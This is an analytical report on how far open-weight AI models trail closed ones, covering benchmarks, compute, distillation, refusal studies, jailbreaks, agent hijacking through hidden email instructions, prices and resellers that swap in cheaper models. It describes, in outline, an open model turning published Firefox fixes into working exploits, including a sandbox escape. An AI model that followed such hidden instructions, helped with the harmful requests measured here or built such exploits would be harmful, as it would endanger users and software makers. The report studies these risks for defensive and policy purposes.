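Developers can raise a model's score more than its ability by training it on a public test or very similar problems. They can't easily do this when the questions are unpublished. CAISI used both public and unpublished tests. The scores below are percentages, compared with those of two closed models on sale at the time.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
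|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: public, graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME: public, school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified: public, repairing real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: not public, rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench: public, building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

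The open-weight model matches Opus 4.8 on the science and mathematics tests, but on PortBench it scores little more than half as high as GPT-5.5. PortBench's secrecy can't fully explain the difference, because the gap is just as wide on ExploitBench, which is public. The science and mathematics tests have also become too easy. When every good model scores above 90 percent, a better one can't score much higher.

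A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, tried to measure directly how publishing a benchmark affects the gap. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. This produced about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

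The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run private tests through an outside hosting company to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower an open-weight model's score without anyone noticing. Some "private" tests are also only partly private, and closed models' scores may be inflated where their developers have had access to the questions. Even so, Epoch AI and CAISI both found evidence that open-weight models do worse on unpublished tests, so a lag estimated from public benchmarks alone is probably too short.

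The gap also depends on the kind of task. AISI tested models on short hacking problems and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short problems. On a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about where the older Opus 4.5 had. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse, falling below a closed model that was seven months older and had never been the best at hacking. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it loses track of a long plan.

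Other estimates for hacking are mostly close to these. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and put open-weight models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes an index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. On that index, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same page gives a lag of about seven months on a largely unrelated test, reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

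All these lags start from a closed model's release, but developers finish models before they release them, and some never go on general sale. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. They calculate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. An open-weight model that matched Fable 5 four months after its release would then be nearly eight months behind Anthropic's internal model. This matters more to a government that wants to know how much warning it will have than to customers, who can't buy an unreleased model.

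Measuring the lag backwards from each open-weight release also leaves out the gaps that no open-weight model has closed yet. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2's lag of four to seven months comes from comparing it with models released before those jumps, and AISI warns that this lag does not predict how long open-weight models will take to make similar ones.

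Some differences result from how the tester runs the model. CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI recommends for mathematics and found scores 5 to 10 percent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest just a few weeks after that peak, in January 2025, when DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, and it has grown since.

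Two model releases in those weeks explain part of the contradiction. DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model, matched a closed model from the previous March, and R1, a reasoning model, matched OpenAI's o1-preview, which was about four months old. A measure that tracks the best open-weight model on a general index shows a sudden improvement, and later releases have kept the lag short. A measure that smooths over many separate benchmarks, several of them private, gives more weight to tests on which later open-weight models did not keep up.

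Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that could produce both patterns. A closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then other laboratories work out what it did and close the gap. They use different benchmarks for each of three periods, because old tests become too easy and old models do very poorly on new ones. At the start of the first period, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a combined score of 75.7, compared with 39.9 for Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and open-weight models caught up in July 2024. In the second period, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, they took 8.5 months to catch up. In the third, the period of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

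They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period. Three periods are very little evidence for a trend, and the third figure depends on the starting model. They also tested GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, and no open-weight model passed it for six months. That is shorter than 8.5 months, but more than half as long.

The evidence that the lag has shortened is better for hacking, because AISI used the same 70 tasks throughout. It measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those released in spring 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months doesn't show whether the lag has grown again since spring, because it is based on different tests and a different matching rule.

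### Compute, copying and distillation

The main reason to expect open-weight models to stay behind is that their developers have less computing power (compute). Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI's former name) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). More compute lets developers train larger models and run more experiments, which use most of a laboratory's compute.

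Better algorithms and data make up for some of this over time. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. With this trend alone, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 15 months to reach the leader's present level. The measured lags are much shorter, so open developers must also be catching up in other ways.

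One way to narrow the capability gap is to copy methods. Researchers change employers, talk to one another and read papers, and knowing that a method works makes it worth reproducing. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months. But a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept improving. Leading laboratories can also copy from others, most easily from developers that publish their weights and methods.

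Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps trailing developers much more than leading ones. Epoch AI cites a case in which about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, though several of China's leading laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not reply to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim.

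Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. In the sixfold-a-year calculation, a threefold saving would reduce the 15 months to about eight, and a fivefold saving to under five. That range covers most of the measured lags. The calculation is rough because it treats a company's whole yearly spending as if it went into a single model, but it fits the evidence even if Chinese laboratories are no better at research than American ones.

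The smaller a distilled model is, the less of the original's capability it retains. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on the science test GPQA, against 71.5 percent for R1, while a version with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their makers targeted than on other tasks. Learning to act as an agent usually takes a lot of trial and error, which a model can't get just by training on another model's answers. Outsiders also can't distil a model that its developer keeps private.

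Developers can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive part of training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that GLM-5.3, announced in August, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the later and usually cheaper stage in which a developer teaches the base model to reason and carry out tasks. A chip shortage therefore may not immediately slow a laboratory.

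Some strong open-weight models may have been trained with less compute than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4 Pro, the model with the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's data. The uncertainty in that estimate is larger than the gap to the threshold, so V4 Pro could be above or below it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24, is more clearly below it.

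### Which developers choose to publish

The lag also depends on which companies decide to publish weights. By Epoch AI's index, it disappeared for a time in 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the score of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open-weight model caught up because Meta, one of the richest companies in the industry, paid to train it and published the weights. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than the 2.7 × 10^25 used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

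Meta has since become less open. Its Muse Spark model of April 2026 was available only through Meta's own interface, though the company planned to offer open versions of its newer models eventually. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success. A few such decisions could change the lag by months, even if laboratories' technical knowledge stayed the same. The lag would be zero if Anthropic or OpenAI published its best model, and it would grow every day if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI all stopped publishing.

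### The gap in November 2026

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models. The projection starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months, and assumes that tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation will slow Chinese laboratories. The article reports that Z.AI has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling because American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning.

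That month, the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The 18-point gap is twice June's, but Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the meantime. The changes included a new test of how often a model makes things up, on which the Chinese models did slightly worse. Some of the increase therefore comes from the new scoring and some from the strong new American models, but the published totals don't show how much comes from each. Converting the gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first reached 47 on the new scale.

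There are good reasons to expect a longer lag in 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. It also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. Rich laboratories can also run more copies of their best models to help with research, and this advantage may grow as the models get better at it.

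But chip limits take time to affect released models, and Epoch AI's last general estimate of the gap, from May, is four months. A new estimate won't be directly comparable, because Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind its index in November.

### Models that run on one gaming card

The largest open-weight models are too large to run well on most people's own computers. A graphics card runs a model well only if the whole model fits in the card's memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in 2025, has 32 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimated that it can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, assuming that users compress the weights to about half a byte per parameter and that the text being processed and overhead take up about 9 gigabytes. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and its weights would fill about 17 such cards even after the same compression.

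In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one graphics card with the best models of any kind. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and about 7.4 months on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the lag was 12.4 months. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than the benchmarks suggest. The LM Arena result is consistent with that. Epoch AI's calculation of which models fit on a card also assumes fairly short texts. A reasoning model that writes long answers needs more memory, which leaves less room for weights.

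More recent evidence suggests a wider gap, though nobody seems to have repeated the measurement. In November 2026, two small models that people can run at home (Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini from the American company Thinking Machines) each scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open-weight model scored 47 and the best closed model 65. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. GPT-5.4 reached that level in March 2026, so a home user would be at least a year and a half behind the closed frontier. Osman called his forecast conservative.

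A person who wants to avoid every control point therefore falls further behind the frontier than the four- or six-month figures suggest. Using an open-weight model near the frontier requires either several expensive machines or a hosting provider, which can close the user's account. A gaming computer is enough to run a 2025-level model.

### Good enough for what?

A user deciding whether to switch models needs to know whether the weaker one can do a particular job, which the lag between the two doesn't show. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on CAISI's science questions, so a user with similar questions could switch without getting worse answers. A programmer who needed to rewrite a whole program in another language would get much worse results from GLM-5.2.

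Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it on the combined score they compiled. They credit Anthropic's better software around the model, and they think developers can easily train for public benchmarks. This suggests that benchmarks understate the reasons for staying with a closed model.

Other evidence suggests that benchmark leads overstate those reasons for some work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If a person has to check and correct the work whichever model does it, a model some months behind may be nearly as useful.

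For harmful uses, the lag suggests when an ability will become free to download. AISI treats it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. That protection ends once an open-weight model can do the harmful task. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking when Epoch AI tested it on Firefox in October 2026. Mozilla had published the code for some security fixes before the updates reached users, and GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

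## Controlled tests of safeguards, harm and quality

The capability lag gives a rough idea of what users lose by leaving a regulated model. But users also gain something if the regulated model would refuse their requests, and customers of a resale service may not get the model they paid for. Researchers have studied both issues by sending the same requests to the alternatives and to the regulated models.

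### How often models refuse

Bugaud wrote 140 scenarios for *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), 20 in each of seven areas of wrongdoing. Each scenario had two versions. One asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, as an auditor might, and the other asked for help committing the harm and avoiding detection. Five open-weight models answered every version three times. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how much harmful guidance it contained, and a score of 3 or more counted as help. Bugaud also tested five closed models on the scenarios. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each group helped with.

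| Area | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Corruption | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Environmental crime | 24.7 | 3.7 |
| Election manipulation | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Labour abuses | 49.7 | 3.7 |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7 | 16.4 |
| Surveillance | 85.7 | 9.4 |

The open-weight models helped with about 42 percent of the requests overall, and the closed models with about 5 percent. Both groups were most willing to help with scientific fraud and surveillance, which, unlike trafficking or bribery, have no dedicated criminal law or enforcement agency in the United States. Bugaud noticed this pattern after the tests and lists other possible causes, such as how often each subject appears in training text.

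Among the open-weight models, the area of wrongdoing explained 36 percent of the variation in results, and the choice of model explained 15 percent. The individual models still differed widely:

| Model | Type | Harmful requests helped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Open-weight | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32 billion parameters) | Open-weight | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3 | Open-weight | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3 | Open-weight | 39.8 |
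| Llama 3.3 | Open-weight | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.2 |

Llama 3.3 is much closer to GPT-4.1 than to Mistral Nemo, so some of the difference comes from how carefully each developer trained its model to refuse rather than from openness itself.

Bugaud also tested the two groups under different conditions. The open-weight models ran without any added instructions or filters, while the closed ones ran through GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, a programming assistant with its own instructions and possibly its own filters. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a finished product and a download, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. GPT-5.2's figure is probably too high, because filters blocked many of its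 requests and Bugaud left these out of the score, which left only four scenarios in some areas.

None of the open-weight models in the study is near the frontier, and four of the five are small enough to run on the gaming card described earlier. Another weakness is that the judge, Gemma 3, was also one of the models under test. A second model agreed with about 95 percent of a sample of its verdicts, but no human checked them. Much of the help was also fairly thin. If only scores of 4 or 5 count, the open-weight models' rate falls from 14.7 to 1.7 percent for trafficking and from 49.7 to 5.7 percent for labour abuses, though it is still 56.7 percent for surveillance.

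Wording made a large difference to whether the models helped. Across the study, requests phrased as engineering tasks got more help. In the labour scenarios, the open-weight models never helped exploit migrants, but they helped with 84 percent of the requests to monitor workers, which read like ordinary management problems.

### Refusals by the strongest open-weight models

SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested a far more capable model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI also judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these areas.

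CAISI sent 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. It still refused most when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it refused none of 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on software and stated no bad intention.

GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to react more to the stated purpose than to the work itself, which would explain how both testers could be right. An attacker can leave the purpose out. But refusing the work itself would also hinder security staff, who build attacks to test their own systems. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models.

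The next version, GLM-5.3, is more capable, but its safeguards are easy to bypass. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its refusals between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.AI. They also compared a model without external filters to a product that has them, though malicious users do face that choice.

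Z.AI delayed publishing the weights because of the hacking risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. Z.AI later released the weights, which ended those restrictions.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. Refusal rates for open-weight models therefore measure only how well the safeguards work against people who leave them in place. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

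Some safeguards protect the user, who has no reason to remove them. An AI agent that reads someone's email may come across hidden instructions from an attacker and follow them, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. None of the 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A business that moves to GLM-5.2 would give up some security, but much less than it might expect from the refusal tests.

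### The Firefox test

A refusal matters only if the model could have done the task. The strongest evidence on this comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the Epoch AI study of GLM-5.3 and Firefox. It concerns the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. Mozilla describes its published fixes as routine improvements to avoid drawing attention to them.

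KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes a test that put GLM-5.3 in the position of an attacker with no inside knowledge. The model received a particular version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day of release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that hadn't reached users yet, then gave it no more help. It had to work out which changes were about security, choose the flaws and build a web page that stole a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. Such a page could also steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

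Firefox has 200 million users, and GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, so an attacker could have spent about $6,000 to keep a working attack on Firefox for nearly six weeks.

The six successes are not independent. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that each attack also used the same unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found anew each time, to escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, released on 27 October, after the researchers reported it, so an attack on later versions would need another way out of the sandbox. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome, but failed.

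Closed models could do similar work earlier. In a test described in June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Anthropic's public models could build some attacks too, but only with their safeguards turned off. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders' head start lasted about five months.

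The Firefox result is mostly a problem for software makers to solve. Users can't protect themselves during the patch gap because there is no update to install yet. Developers can no longer hide a fix by describing it as routine if a model can read the change and recognise what it repairs. The researchers advise developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Defenders can also run GLM-5.3 themselves, and $1,000 a release is a small sum for the maker of a major browser.

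### How much harm the models add

Other tests suggest that open-weight models still fail at many attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, bounded tasks and solved none of the long attack scenarios. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, according to CAISI, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, tested without safeguards, did so in 20 tasks on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* interprets this as a sign that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants.

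The Firefox test came later and used a better model, so that judgment now looks too relaxed for Firefox. It may still hold for Chrome, since the 41 tasks all involve V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and GLM-5.3 also failed against Chrome.

The safeguards on closed models therefore protect only some targets. An attacker whom Anthropic turns away can use GLM-5.3 against Firefox, so the refusal achieves little. If the target is Chrome, the refusal denies the attacker a model that would probably have done better. This is the leakage calculation from the theory, in which moving requests to an uncensored model increases harm only if that model is good enough at the job. Because open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, the set of targets that refusals protect will keep changing.

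The harm the models add in practice is much harder to measure. People could exploit the patch gap before language models existed, but this took scarce expertise. To measure the added harm, a researcher would have to compare attackers who have the model with equally skilled attackers who don't, then find out how many would attack and whether defenders would catch them. Epoch AI and CAISI tested models working alone, which shows what an attacker could now buy for $1,000, but not how many attacks will result.

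### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer that wants to publish weights safely can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. If this works, removing the model's safeguards does not expose that material, and a malicious user would have to teach it to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards had been added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous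 information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

These were small models. A much larger one might work out some of the missing material from the general biology it retains. A user would also need to find the removed text to supply it, which is difficult if the text is obscure but not if a simple search turns it up.

Filtering suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small specialist literature, and a model without it can still be good at most of what customers want. It is less suited to hacking because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as fixing one. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would also ruin the model's programming ability, which is one of the main things people pay for.

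GLM-5.3 shows two more difficulties with filtering training data. Axios reports that Z.AI improved the model's hacking by letting it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. No filter on the training text would have prevented that. In the Firefox test, the model worked from material it read during the test, such as Mozilla's published fixes, which it could still have read if old reports of attacks had been deleted from its training data.

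Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't repair models that people have already downloaded, and it depends on the developer's willingness. A government could require the companies it regulates to filter, but a foreign developer that wants the best possible scores might choose not to.

### Whether resold models are the real ones

In theory, customers of a resale service get the regulated model, including its safeguards. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, mainly at the German information security research centre CISPA, checked whether this is true in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They looked for resale services in the published code of academic papers.

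Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with released code from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of these, 92 used paid access to a language model, and 21 of the 92 sent requests to a resale service. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same web addresses, which led them to more services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They ended with 17 services that appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where the developers of some closed models don't sell access.

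Zhang and colleagues audited three services in detail, choosing them because they were popular, open to the public and offered a wide range of models. They requested the same eight models from each, giving 24 combinations of service and model ("endpoints"), and compared the results with those from the developers' own interfaces.

A fingerprinting program checked which model was behind each endpoint by sending it chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because their answers matched a different model. Three more matched the right model poorly.

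| Model the customer asked for | Model the answers resembled | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of DeepSeek's model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length | 2 |
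| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

The 45.83 percent therefore covers different kinds of mismatch. In four cases, the customer seems to have received a newer or larger model than advertised. This is a problem for a scientist who needs to know which model produced the results, but it may not bother anyone else. In seven cases, the model was weaker or older, and in four of those seven the customer seems to have unknowingly used a small open-weight model.

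The program's errors can't explain most of these failures. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged an endpoint running the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed a substitution 5 percent of the time. At that false-positive rate, testing 24 endpoints that all ran the advertised model would produce fewer than one false positive on average. A fingerprint is still only a probable match and can't show whether the seller meant to deceive anyone.

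In another test, Zhang and colleagues checked statistically whether each service's answers could have come from the official model, running 22 comparisons per service. One service failed 19, another failed 14 and the best failed 7. A service that used the official model should fail about one by chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams. It answered 83.82 percent of questions correctly through Google's own interface, but averaged about 37 percent through the three resale services. On a legal reasoning test, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resale services than through Google's interface.

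Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, so a swapped model is not the obvious explanation. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem. Its answers agreed with the official ones almost equally often at each service, between 49.57 and 49.65 percent of the time. That suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or the same altered settings, but the audit couldn't establish one. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Chat did much better, giving answers consistent with the official ones in 81 to 97 percent of cases on the medical and legal tests.

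Customers may not notice a swap if their work is easy. Qwen2.5-7B, which seems to have stood in for GPT-4o-mini at one service, scored 42.9 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 44.6 percent for the real GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics it scored 3.3 percent against 14.4. This counts against the earlier prediction that resold access should attract people with demanding work, since a weaker model is most likely to hurt them. A reseller who secretly forwards requests to a small open-weight model also doesn't pay the developer's price, and so can charge less than an honest competitor.

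Resold access did not consistently weaken safeguards. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests with four known jailbreaks and scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. With the jailbreak that worked best on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official model scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.68. With another jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one resold service and 0.02 officially, both very low. A lower score may only mean that the resold model gave worse answers. Criminals would have little reason to choose these services for their permissiveness, though they may choose them for other reasons, such as anonymity.

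The detailed findings cover three services over a short period. The market changes quickly, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. They found the services through researchers who publish their code, so the sample leaves out companies, programmers and ordinary users who buy the same access privately. More than a fifth of the projects in the first search used a resale service, but this doesn't show how many people outside universities use one, or how many of them get the wrong model.

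## Market data on price and use

Most customers want ordinary work done at a reasonable price rather than a model that never refuses, and their main alternative to a closed model is a lawful open-weight one. Companies now regularly choose between the two, and their spending shows how much extra they will pay for the better model.

### Why hosts undercut each other

In July 2026 The Economist reported, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times, that the average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Cost per task is more useful than price per token because one model may need far more tokens than another to do the same job.

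Fable cost nearly 70 times as much as DeepSeek's model partly because only Anthropic and its partners can sell it, so its price can cover the cost of training and leave a profit. Anyone with enough chips can download DeepSeek's weights and sell the same model. These hosts never paid for the training, so they only have to cover their chips, electricity and staff. Customers can switch to another host if one charges much more than that, and the Manhattan Institute points out that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

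Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5 on OpenRouter, while 16 companies sold DeepSeek-V3. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. DeepSeek can't control what other companies charge for its models. In July 2026 it charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, and the cheapest rival host charged $0.18. Around the start of December, more than 40 hosts were selling the successor, V4.1 Flash, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. They charged about $0.65 per million output tokens and less than one cent per million input tokens. Input is so cheap partly because hosts give a large discount on text the model has just processed, and software agents send the same text repeatedly.

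Prices still seem to be some way above computing costs. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that DeepSeek's paid interface had a gross margin of 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026. Its customers therefore paid almost six times the direct cost of serving them. But the company as a whole lost 715 million yuan (about $106 million), presumably because it also pays for research and training, which rival hosts don't.

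Moonshot is trying to avoid that position. It published K3's weights in late July, and Nolan reports that it was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from hosting the model. At 30 percent, a host that spent $0.70 on computing would have to charge $1.00 to break even. The talks were at an early stage, but an agreement would keep K3's price on those clouds above the cost of running it.

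Some open-weight models are also expensive to run, no matter how many hosts compete. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Tunguz (2026) compared July's list prices, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The cheapest open-weight model was about 90 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, but the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15 percent cheaper.

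### Prices since July

Anthropic made its best model cheaper in November. Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less to use than the previous version, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). If the earlier price had not changed since July and the new model uses the same number of tokens, a task that cost $2.75 in July now costs about $2.20. That is still more than twice K3's July price.

The average price customers pay has fallen much faster. Walker (2026), OpenRouter's head of insights, reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that it dropped on OpenRouter from $0.77 per million tokens in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026.

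Part of this decline in the average price happened because customers moved to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no seller changes a price. In a September 2026 survey of American companies, reported in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), prices averaged $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. If those prices stayed fixed while the open-weight share of tokens rose from 20 to 60 percent, the overall average would fall from $0.59 to $0.36.

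### Who uses open-weight models

Open-weight models process most of the tokens on two marketplaces that publish figures, OpenRouter and AI Gateway, but receive a much smaller share of the spending. Nagle and Yue collected the first set of OpenRouter figures below, and Walker published the second. AI Gateway belongs to Vercel, which sells software tools to developers. Kitson (2026) reported its August figures in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reported its September figures.

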